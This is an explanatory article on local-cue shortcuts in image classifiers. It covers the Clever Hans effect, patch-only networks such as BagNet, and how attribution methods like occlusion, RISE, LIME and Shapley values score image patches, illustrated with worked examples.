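# Local-Cue Shortcuts in Deep Image Classifiers and Patch-Based Attribution

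## Image classifiers, shortcuts and attribution maps

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one class from a fixed list, such as "garbage truck" or "minivan". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which apply many simple arithmetic steps in sequence. Training on labelled examples sets the adjustable numbers in these steps, called weights. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of unseen test images it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which part of an image the label depends on, and sometimes that part is incidental to the object.

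Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. They took CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying texts, and fitted a simple classifier on top of it to distinguish eight kinds of truck. It labelled 85.0% of the test images correctly. Some of the garbage-truck photographs have a text logo in the lower left corner, and the researchers traced the similarity between CLIP's representations of two of these photographs to the logo. When they pasted a similar logo into all 400 test images, accuracy fell to 80.5%, and 43 of the 78 errors (55.1%) were other vehicles labelled "garbage truck". The accuracy of a network of the same basic design that had learned from class labels fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%.

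The logo helped the CLIP-based classifier correctly label some garbage trucks, for a reason unrelated to garbage trucks. But the logo did not fully determine the classifier's answers, since four in five images kept the correct label with the logo pasted in.

Researchers look for such influences with attribution maps, which are heatmaps that score each pixel or patch for its contribution to a classification. A patch is a small, usually square, region of the input image. Researchers often use two public image collections in this work. ImageNet, in its usual form, holds about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels. A patch of 16 × 16 pixels therefore covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image but only a tiny part of most ImageNet photographs.

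### From pixels to logits

The network takes in a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the label. To get probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results over all classes. A pasted logo can therefore lower the probability of "minivan" without changing the minivan's logit, by raising the logit for "garbage truck".

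Convolutional networks and vision transformers compute the logits from the grid in different ways. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3, across the grid. At each position, the layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers under the filter, then applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative results to zero. The filter's weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge does so anywhere in the image. The next layer applies its own filters to the results.

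A unit in the first layer thus depends on 3 × 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer depends on 3 × 3 units of the first, which together cover 5 × 5 pixels, and a unit in the third covers 7 × 7. The part of the input image that can influence a unit is called its receptive field. A layer with filters of width *k* widens the receptive field by (*k* − 1) × *j* pixels, where *j* is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. Most networks use coarser grids in deeper layers, which increases *j* and makes the receptive field widen quickly. In ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, the final receptive field is wider than the usual input of 224 × 224 pixels.

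At the end, a standard ResNet averages the vectors from all remaining positions and multiplies the average by one set of weights per class. Written out, the logit of class *c* is

z_c = b_c + (1/N) · (w_c·h_1 + w_c·h_2 + … + w_c·h_N),

where h_i is the vector at position *i*, w_c the weights for the class and b_c a constant. The logit is a plain sum with one term per position. It is tempting to read the terms as the contributions of N separate patches, but that reading holds only if each h_i has a small receptive field. In ResNet-50 the mixing of distant regions has happened long before the sum, and h_i can carry information from anywhere in the picture.

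*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which first cuts an image into patches. Cutting an image of H × W pixels into squares of P × P gives N = HW/P² patches, or 196 for a 224 × 224 image with P = 16. The network arranges the 768 colour values of each patch in one row, converts the row into a vector through a learned linear map, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The result is a patch token, the network's vector for that position. The sequence also includes the class token, an extra vector that does not correspond to any patch.

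In each layer's attention step, every token computes a set of weights over all the tokens and adds the weighted mixture of their contents to its own. A small network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classification step reads only the class token and turns it into logits.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that convolutional networks have locality built into every layer, whereas attention is global and a ViT must learn almost all spatial relations from the data. The first attention step can already combine information from opposite corners of the image. A token that starts as a description of one patch therefore soon includes information from other patches, so a heatmap of a late layer's tokens is not necessarily a heatmap of the image patches in the same positions.

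### Shortcuts and Clever Hans

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls rules like the garbage-truck classifier's "shortcuts", meaning decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. A test set with the same layout can't show which rule it learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

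Under this definition, a shortcut is a decision rule that fits the training images and works on new images from the same source, but fails on images from a different source. Only a few of the rules that work on new images from the same source also work on images from a different one. Nothing in the training data marks a shortcut as wrong. People judge it wrong because they intended the classifier to use shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

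A local cue is a visual pattern in a small region of an image that helps predict the label, such as a logo, a wheel, or the fingers around a caught fish. Some local cues are also shortcuts, but the two categories differ. A wheel is a local cue but not a shortcut for "truck", because it is reasonable evidence that the image shows one. Grass is a shortcut for "cow", and networks that rely on it fail on cows at the beach, but it isn't a local cue when it fills the whole background, as it can.

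The field has not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that fails under a shift in the data, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can break. A large, visible logo fits the first two definitions but might not fit the third. Their own definition compares two features, α and β, using a score for pairs of images. A pair's score is 1 if the model gives both images the same label and 0 if not, minus 1 if the true labels agree. S_α is the average score over pairs that differ in α but agree in β. A negative S_α suggests that α misled the model into giving different labels to images that share a true label. S_β is the average over pairs that differ in β but agree in α, and α is a shortcut relative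 to β if S_α is less than S_β.

This definition is measurable but very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature tracks the true label perfectly, any model with accuracy strictly between zero and one has a shortcut relative to that feature, and nearly every real classifier falls in that range. The definition based on changed conditions is more useful for local cues, because an experimenter can paste a logo into an image or paint it out and see how the classifier's output changes.

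An older name for this problem, Clever Hans, comes from a horse that belonged to Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin and appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In his 1907 study, *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only 6% (two trials) of the 35 where he certainly could not. He was responding to movements of the questioner's head and trunk. People unknowingly bent slightly forward after posing a problem, and the horse began to tap. At the right count they jerked their heads up by a barely visible amount, and he stopped. Pfungst could control the horse's responses by making these movements deliberately.

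In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, it was impossible to tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and 72% of his answers in those trials were right. Von Osten counted such trials as ones without sight, which made it seem that Hans could answer without seeing anybody. Masking part of a photograph can mislead in the same way if an edge of the cue stays visible.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, applied the name of the horse Clever Hans to machine learning. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain the term as being right for the "wrong" reason, and mention a competition-winning classifier that recognised boats by the water and horses by a copyright watermark. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that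 deciding which reasons are wrong often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge of the subject.

### Four claims about a patch

Suppose an attribution map lights up over the logo on a garbage truck. A reader might take it as support for any of these claims:

1. The patch contains information about the label.
2. The patch is sufficient: the classifier keeps its label when everything else is masked.
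3. The classifier relies on the patch when it has the whole image.
4. We know the computation that leads from the patch to the label.

Information is a property of the data, so a logo that appears mostly on garbage trucks is informative about them whether or not a particular network relies on it. Anders and colleagues show this difference between information and reliance using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made ten versions of it, and in each they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit and left everything else white, so colour was a perfect sign of that digit wherever it occurred. They trained one small convolutional network on each version, then tested it on digits that all had that colour. Although the colour cue had been equally available to every network, some lost little accuracy while others fell to about 10%, the level of a model that goes by colour and ignores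 shape.

Sufficiency concerns the model's behaviour on an altered image. A classifier might output "garbage truck" whenever it detects either the logo or the loading hopper. On a photograph with both, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, because removing only one doesn't change the output. If the classifier instead requires both, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Real incidental cues tend to follow the either-or pattern. Anders and colleagues observe that such cues nearly always appear alongside genuine features of the class, so a correct prediction need not depend on them.

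Reliance is the causal dependence of a classifier's output on a cue. Experimenters measure it by changing the cue, and the result can depend on which change they make. With the either-or classifier, painting out the logo on a garbage truck whose hopper is visible doesn't change the label, but pasting the logo onto a minivan changes the label to "garbage truck". An experimenter who only removed the logo would miss the dependence.

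An attribution map is faithful to the degree that it matches the classifier's actual reliance on each part of the image, and a bright spot does not guarantee such reliance. Anders and colleagues studied a watermark associated with the garbage-truck class, found in the lower left corner of ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels. Their attribution maps gave the watermark high scores. But when they pasted it into every validation image from 100 classes, accuracy hardly changed, a result they call "somewhat surprising". When they did the same with the pattern of cut lines from the "jigsaw puzzle" class, accuracy collapsed. The maps may have overstated the watermark's influence. Or the watermark may have raised the garbage-truck logit, but seldom by enough to overtake the correct class, and accuracy changes only when the predicted label does. Measuring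 the change in the logits would help to decide between these explanations.

Information, sufficiency and reliance concern what a classifier uses or could use, while computation concerns how it reasons. CLIP might respond to the shapes of the letters in the logo, to a block of high contrast in one corner, or to a close match with something in its training data. All three could produce the same heatmap and the same fall in accuracy, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internals. In an early layer of CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the five feature maps (the grids of values that single filters produce) that responded most to text, and accuracy on the images with pasted logos recovered from 80.5% to 85.0%. This identifies a stage through which the logo's influence passes, but doesn't show how the later layers use it.

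*Inference Dynamics* (2026) draws the same distinction between input heatmaps, which score each pixel's importance, and its own study of what controls a cue's effect on the decision inside the network. It uses a form of activation patching, replacing internal values from one run of the network with those from a run on the same image without the cue. It also separates two outcomes that are easy to confuse, since an intervention can erase every decodable trace of a cue from the internal values without restoring the decision the network reaches on the cue-free image.

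## Networks that can only use small patches

An ordinary ResNet computes each logit as a sum of one term per position, but each term can depend on the whole image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) shrank the receptive field so that each term depends only on a small patch. Their network, BagNet, scores the patches separately and averages the scores. It cannot combine the contents of distant patches, so its heatmap shows exactly what each patch contributes to the logit.

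BagNet's name comes from bag-of-features models, the leading approach to object recognition before deep learning. These models sorted image fragments into a vocabulary of "visual words", counted the words and classified the image from the counts, ignoring where each fragment lay. The best of them ranked the correct class among their top five for about 75% of ImageNet images, a measure called top-5 accuracy. BagNet replaces the explicit vocabulary with a deep network that learns what to extract from each patch.

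### How BagNet computes a logit

BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of the 3 × 3 filters replaced by 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter combines only the values at a single position, so it adds processing without widening the receptive field. According to *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses the 33-pixel version, 3 × 3 filters remain in one layer near the start and one layer in the first block of each of the four later stages. Neighbouring inputs to these five layers are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels apart. Each layer widens the receptive field by twice that distance, so the field grows from 1 pixel to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33. Brendel and Bethge also built versions that stop at 17 and 9 pixels.

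From each patch x_i the network computes 2,048 features, g(x_i). One linear classifier, the same for all patches, converts them into a score for each class *c*:

e_{i,c} = w_c·g(x_i) + b_c

The logit is the average over all N patches:

z_c = (1/N) · (e_{1,c} + e_{2,c} + … + e_{N,c})

The heatmap for class *c* is the grid of scores e_{i,c}. Because the classifier and the average are both linear, averaging the features before classifying, as a standard ResNet does, gives the same logit as averaging these scores.

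Suppose an image has four patches that don't overlap, and two classes compete for it. The scores here are invented:

| Patch | Score for "tench" | Score for "goldfish" |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers | 8 | 0 |
| Scales | 3 | 6 |
| Green water | 1 | 1 |
| Sleeve | 0 | 1 |
| Average (the logit) | 3 | 2 |

The label is "tench", and the fingers contribute 8/4 = 2 of the tench logit's 3 points. If the fingers are covered with a flat grey that scores 0 for both classes, the tench logit falls to 1, the goldfish logit stays at 2, and the label changes to "goldfish". The tench logit would fall by exactly 2 whatever the other three patches contained, because covering the fingers doesn't change the scores of those patches. In an ordinary network, covering the fingers could change the scores at all four positions, and then the fall could not be predicted from the 8 on the map.

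This exactness applies to logits but not to probabilities. The probability of "tench" drops from 73% to 27% here only because the goldfish logit is close; if that logit were much lower, the same loss of 2 would hardly change the probability. The effect of covering a patch also depends on the score of what replaces it. If flat grey scored −4 for "tench", covering the fingers would lower the logit by 3. In a real BagNet the patches also overlap, so covering one region changes the score of every patch that includes part of it.

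### ImageNet accuracy and the tench

With 33-pixel patches, BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. With 17-pixel patches, which each cover about 0.6% of a 224 × 224 image, it reached 80.5%, about the same as the 2012 network AlexNet. To classify an image, BagNet adds up evidence from patches across the whole image, but it does not record how they are arranged.

Counting the patches that favour a class works nearly as well as using their exact scores. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every score above a threshold with 1 and every other score with 0, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original for some thresholds.

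Since every score belongs to a known patch, Brendel and Bethge could search the validation images for each class's highest-scoring patches. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, these often showed fingers in front of a greenish background. Anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch, so fingers predict the label. Text on the cover was the main evidence for "book jacket", so the network confused book jackets with T-shirts and websites. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. For "groom", the highest-scoring patches showed where a suit meets a neck.

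In the sample heatmaps, most of the evidence lay on the object, often on an animal's eyes or legs, and the forest behind a deer contributed almost nothing. But where the fingers do score highly, BagNet certainly relies on them, because their score is part of the sum that determines its prediction. This doesn't show whether other networks rely on them too.

### Do ordinary networks behave like BagNet?

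Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet with several standard convolutional networks, mainly VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169 (the numbers give the layers). In the simplest comparison, VGG-16's logits had a correlation of 0.70 with those of BagNet when BagNet used 9-pixel patches, 0.79 with 17-pixel patches and 0.88 with 33-pixel patches. This is weak evidence that the networks classify images in a similar way, since any two accurate networks tend to give high logits to the same correct classes. Brendel and Bethge call it only a first hint.

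A network that ignores arrangement should tolerate scrambling. Cutting up an image and shuffling the pieces creates artificial edges, so they used an algorithm that synthesises a new image with the same texture statistics as the original but a different layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on these texturised images, many of which people find very hard to recognise. The algorithm works by matching statistics of a network's hidden layers, though, so it may preserve just what a network like VGG-16 uses. It fails for ResNets and DenseNets, for reasons that were unclear, which left the deeper networks out of this test. (The wider debate about texture and shape belongs with the experiments on cues.)

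Additivity is a stricter requirement. If patches contribute separately, the effect of masking several distant regions together must equal the sum of the effects of masking each one alone:

z(x) − z(x with all regions masked) = Σ_i [z(x) − z(x with region i masked)]

The either-or classifier from the first section violates this equation, because masking the logo or the hopper alone changes nothing, while masking both changes the label. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row, about a quarter of the image, with its average colour. They then correlated the two sides of the equation, the joint effect of masking these patches and the sum of their separate effects. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart, and interactions increased in deeper and more accurate networks. This correlation can miss interactions,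 because it would still be perfect if the joint effect were always half the sum.

Finally, they used BagNet's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from the other networks. They masked the 100 highest-scoring squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and recorded the average probability that remained for the network's leading class. For comparison they chose squares with four attribution methods that have access to the tested network's internals. DeepLIFT was the best of these four, and the 17-pixel BagNet beat it on every network:

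| Network tested | Probability left after masking by DeepLIFT | Probability left after masking by BagNet-17 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.326 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.371 |

Surprisingly, heatmaps from BagNet do better than methods that can inspect the network under test. The parts that matter to BagNet evidently matter to the other networks too. The table also shows that the deeper networks keep more of their confidence, which fits the additivity result. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow "at least in part" a bag-of-features strategy. The evidence for this is good for VGG-16 but much weaker for ResNet-152.

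A more recent test leaves even less room for a bag of patches. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, so that one arrangement shows a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. A network earns a point only if it labels both pictures correctly. One that simply averaged the scores of those 16 patches would compute identical logits for both pictures and could never earn a point. BagNet scored near chance, which is 1 in 81 with nine categories. (Its patches straddle the seams, so the two pictures do differ slightly for it.)

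The other networks varied widely. A ViT trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6% of the points. SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8%, although the two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy (76.4% and 75.0%). A high score is easier to interpret than a low one, because the pictures are synthetic paintings and a network might score low simply by failing to recognise the wolf in any arrangement.

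BagNet's accuracy therefore shows that ImageNet labels can largely be recovered from local patches without their arrangement, so a network doesn't need to use arrangement to do well on the benchmark. An unrestricted network may use it anyway, and accuracy alone won't show whether it does.

Accuracy on isolated patches also varies between benchmarks. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested trained convolutional networks on patches from the four corners and the centre of each agricultural photograph. Most of these patches contained little of the plant in question. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) lists accuracies of 2.0–7.1% for PlantDoc, a plant-disease collection where uniform guessing gives 3.7%, 85.6–92.4% for WeedCrop, where it gives 50%, and 51.3–55.0% for DeepWeeds, where it gives 11.1%.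 Uniform guessing is a low baseline for DeepWeeds because just over half of the photographs belong to one catch-all class without any of the target weeds, so a network that gave this label to every patch would do about as well. Low accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the patches lack useful cues, because a network trained on whole photographs may handle isolated patches badly.

### A vision transformer without attention

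In a ViT, patches exchange information only through attention, so removing attention produces a patch-only network. Murphy (2026) did this in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, using ViT-Tiny, a small ViT, on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. The network averages the final patch tokens and applies a linear classifier to the result. Removing attention lowered top-1 accuracy by nine percentage points, from 78.2% to 69.2%.

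The comparison with BagNet is loose. ImageNet-100 has a tenth of ImageNet's classes, and each patch token still includes its position vector, which BagNet lacks, so the same grass can score differently at the top and bottom of the image.

Murphy also trained networks between the two extremes. ViT-Tiny has 36 attention heads, the units that carry out attention within its layers. After each head Murphy inserted a noisy channel and charged the network during training for the information it sent:

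total loss = classification loss + β · (information sent by all heads)

A large β penalises communication heavily. Accuracy rose by 1–2 points when the heads sent about one nat (1.44 bits) for every ten patches, and by about 2 more points at around one nat per patch. Without attention, the patches of a single image often favoured more than 50 different classes in total. They favoured fewer as β decreased.

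At β = 10, only one head sent an appreciable amount of information, and it seemed to respond to repetition. To test this, Murphy copied a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. The head's message about the original patch shifted further as the number of copies increased. A similar head appeared in all three training runs. So the most efficient message for these networks to send is roughly that a pattern recurs elsewhere, which is closer to counting patches than to working out how parts fit together. The finding comes from a very small, severely restricted network, and Murphy notes that an ordinary ViT communicates far more densely.

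### The average at the end of ordinary networks

Standard ResNets and many other unrestricted classifiers end with an averaging step called global average pooling. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) treats these networks as multi-instance learners, which are trained on labels for whole bags of items, not for the individual items. Here the image is the bag and the grid cells are the items. The algebra is the same as BagNet's, so these classifiers can also score each cell separately.

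Karjauv shows that such training can produce correct labels for individual cells. In one experiment, each synthetic image contained three to five different geometric symbols, and the training label was the name of one of them, chosen at random. The choice can't be predicted from the image, so the expected accuracy is about 26%, which the trained networks reached. Yet when Karjauv applied the classifier of a small ResNet cell by cell, 94% of the cells that overlapped a symbol received the label of a symbol that was really there.

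On ImageNet, Karjauv read out class scores from each cell of the 7 × 7 grid in five pretrained networks. In over 90% of images, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object. In Swin, a transformer, it also scored highest in at least one background cell in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% when Karjauv covered the object. Much of the evidence in the background cells had evidently come from the object, through attention. For ResNet-50, the share fell from 34.5% to 28.7%. The sum over cells is therefore as exact as BagNet's, but a cell's score cannot be attributed solely to the pixels beneath it.

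ResNet-50 ranked "tench" first in at least one background cell in 32.7% of the tench images when the fish was visible, and in 55.1% when it was covered. The increase may be due to the anglers' hands, which may extend beyond the covered box, or to the mask itself. In one "garden spider" photograph, the mask alone produced this kind of effect. After Karjauv used a generative model to remove the spider, the surrounding cells were correctly labelled "spider web", but covering the empty spot with the same mask changed some of those labels to "garden spider".

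### BagNet as a stand-in for another network

BagNet may help find an ordinary network's weaknesses, even if the two networks differ. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021) tried this on a ResNet-50, using only its outputs. The task was to tell whether a street scene from A2D2, a driving dataset, contained a car. They trained a 17-pixel BagNet on the same data, and both networks reached about 97% accuracy.

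A2D2 labels every pixel by the kind of object it shows, so the researchers could find patches that scored in BagNet's top 1% for "car" but contained no car. Many showed buildings, vegetation or rubbish bins, often with strong edges. The researchers pasted a copy of each patch into the image it came from, at 198 positions in turn, and checked whether the ResNet's output changed to "car".

The ResNet wrongly reported a car in 10% of this set's car-free images before pasting and 20% afterwards. Pasting any patch creates edges that could affect the result, so controls are needed. A patch picked by BagNet fooled the ResNet at an average of 20.6 of the 198 positions, against 11.9 for randomly chosen car-free patches. For BagNet's patches, the average fell to 8.0 when Rosenzweig and colleagues replaced each patch with its average colour, and to 5.3 when they shuffled the pixels. BagNet's patches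 therefore worked at about 1.7 times as many positions as random ones, a useful gain for a search that needs no access to the ResNet's internals, though most positions still had no effect.

The ResNet's response depended strongly on where a patch was pasted. It was most sensitive to patches in the lower left of the image, where oncoming cars appear, and hardly responded to patches above street level. A BagNet cannot represent this dependence on position, so it can be used to find candidate shortcuts but not the conditions under which another network responds to them.

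### Patch-based designs in medicine

Exact patch scores have a practical use in medicine, where many signs of disease are small. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts chest X-rays into 64 squares, runs the same network on each square separately and averages the logits. This restriction barely lowered the AUROC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which was 0.907 compared with 0.908 for the same network applied to whole images. The highest-scoring point fell inside the area a radiologist had outlined in only 48.5% of cases, but this was better than the 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, on the unrestricted network.

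Some medical findings need more context than a patch provides. In *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Medical Image Classification*, Djoumessi, Mensah and Berens (2025) added an attention step after BagNet's patch features and then averaged a map of class scores, as BagNet does. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.8% on retinal photographs graded for age-related macular degeneration, but only from 85.9% to 86.0% on photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. A version trained to keep most scores near zero located diabetic lesions more precisely than plain BagNet did. However, the attention step means a score can depend on other patches in the same window, so it is no longer guaranteed to reflect only 33 × 33 pixels.

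Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, face the same problem in a full vision transformer. Their network gives each final patch token e_i a weight α_i, and the logit is an exact sum:

z_c = b_c + Σ_i α_i · (w_c·e_i)

Training also encourages the network to concentrate the weight on a few tokens. Attention has already mixed information between the tokens by the time they are weighted, so Zhang and colleagues train a second model to estimate which input patches supplied the information in each influential token. They describe its output as approximate and not causal. The network was more accurate than a standard ViT on four medical datasets. On brain scans, for example, its accuracy was 99.3%, compared with 97.3% for the ViT.

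Another reason to doubt this second step is that its training pulls the estimate for a token towards the input vector of the patch at the same position. The resulting map may therefore favour patches that look like that one over patches that supplied information. In tests that insert or delete the highlighted regions, the maps did best on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a set of pneumonia X-rays, the standard attribution methods LIME and Grad-CAM did better.

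Even an exact, local patch score does not show how the network computed it. A 33 × 33 colour patch contains 3,267 numbers, which pass through dozens of layers to produce the score. The high tench score of a finger patch might come from skin colour, parallel edges, or the contrast between pink and green. Brendel and Bethge therefore use "interpretability" only for the way patch evidence combines into a decision.

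*This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) extends the patch-based approach with Proto-BagNet, which compares each patch with ten prototypes, learned examples taken from training images. The network's task was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional eye scans. An ophthalmologist who saw the five disease prototypes without any context recognised each as a form of drusen. When the researchers masked everything except the five best-matching regions for each prototype, the AUROC hardly changed (0.9916 before and 0.9918 after), so those regions were sufficient for the network's performance. Proto-BagNet was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, misclassifying about 16 of the 498 test images compared with about 3.

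A prototype gives the doctor something to compare a patch with. But the network compares the feature vectors of the patch and the prototype, and Brendel and Bethge had already objected to earlier prototype networks that two images can have similar feature vectors without sharing any feature a person would recognise. The ophthalmologist could name what the prototypes showed, but it is still unknown which of their properties the network matches.

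## How attribution methods score the patches of an ordinary network

In an ordinary ResNet or ViT, a patch's effect on the logit depends on the rest of the image, so the patch has no single true contribution, unlike a patch in BagNet. Each attribution method computes a different substitute. Some methods remove patches and measure the change in the output, while others trace the output back through the network's internal values.

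*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) classifies 26 removal methods by three choices: how they remove part of the input, which output they measure, and how they turn the measurements into scores. Let D be the set of all N patches in an image, and let u(S) be the network's score (a logit or a probability) for a class when only the patches in the set S are visible. Occlusion, RISE, LIME and Shapley values all use values of u(S) and differ mainly in how they combine them.

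### Covering one patch at a time

Occlusion covers one patch, leaves the rest of the image in place and records the fall in the score:

a_i = u(D) − u(D without i)

A large positive value means the patch is necessary, or nearly so. A negative value means covering the patch raised the score, perhaps because the patch showed something typical of a competing class.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the top label to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a strong internal response to a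 patch is poor evidence that the label depends on it.

The result also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

### Random masks and linear stand-ins

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once. RISE draws a large number of random masks, runs the network on each masked image, and gives every pixel the average class score over the masks that left it visible:

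a_i = average of u(S) over random sets S that contain i

RISE makes each mask by filling a small grid with random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. The smooth enlargement avoids hard edges, which could themselves affect the network. When a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

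RISE scores a pixel by averaging the network's class score over only the masks that leave that pixel visible. A pixel with no influence therefore scores the average over all masks, not zero, so only differences between pixels in the same map are meaningful.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the same kind of data. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. It then greys out random sets of them, records the network's outputs, and looks for the weights b_i that minimise

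Σ_S π(S) · (u(S) − b_0 − Σ_{i in S} b_i)² + penalty

The factor π(S) makes masked images that resemble the original count more, and the penalty limits how many regions receive a weight. The weight b_i estimates how much region *i* adds to the score when it is visible, assuming that regions contribute separately.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can express the reason. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the original image, no set of weights will describe it well, though a large fitting error can indicate this problem. LIME can also score only the regions it starts with, so *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of dividing up scanned documents, for which ordinary superpixels often work badly.

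### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine revealing the patches of an image one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a patch is the average rise in the class score at the moment it appears, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ u(S with i) − u(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain *i*, and |S| is the number of patches in S. The values add up to u(D) − u(nothing visible). Patches with identical effects get identical values, and a patch that never changes the score gets zero. When two score functions are added, each patch's value for the sum is the sum of its two separate values. This is the only formula with these four properties.

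An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ subsets of patches, so in practice programs estimate Shapley values from a sample of them. KernelSHAP does this with a regression like LIME's. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, LIME's weights equal the Shapley values for one choice of π(S) and the occlusion scores for another.

### One map for three different rules

Suppose patch A shows the logo on a garbage truck and patch B shows the loading hopper. The garbage-truck logit is 0 when both patches are covered and 4 when both are visible. A network could produce these logits by giving 4 if it detects either cue, giving 4 only if it detects both, or adding 2 for each.

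With two patches, the Shapley formula for A reduces to

φ_A = ½ · [u(A) − u(nothing)] + ½ · [u(A and B) − u(B)]

Patch A's value is ½ · 4 + ½ · 0 = 2 for the either-or network, ½ · 0 + ½ · 4 = 2 for the network that needs both cues, and ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2 for the additive network. Patch B gets the same values by symmetry.

| Rule | Logit with only A visible | Logit with only B visible | Logit with both | Occlusion scores (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) |
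|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both cues are needed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Each cue adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

All three networks have the same Shapley map, yet painting out the logo would leave the logit at 4 in the first, cut it to 0 in the second and halve it in the third. The Shapley value divides the 4 points fairly, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the logo.

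Occlusion does separate the three rules, but its maps are ambiguous too. A network that takes its 4 points from the wheels and ignores both A and B also produces zeros for them. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) objects that when several patches carry similar evidence, deleting one changes little, so its importance looks too small. Inserting a single patch into a blank image has the opposite weakness, since A alone scores zero under the "both" rule.

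LIME and RISE don't resolve the ambiguity. If LIME weights all masked images equally and uses no penalty, it gives A and B a weight of 2 each under every rule. Its fit is perfect for the additive network and off by 1 on every masked image for the other two, so the size of the error shows that the patches interact but not how. If RISE shows each patch half the time, it gives both A and B a score of 4 under the first rule, 2 under the second and 3 under the third. A patch with no influence would score 3, 1 and 2, so A and B score 1 point above the background under every rule.

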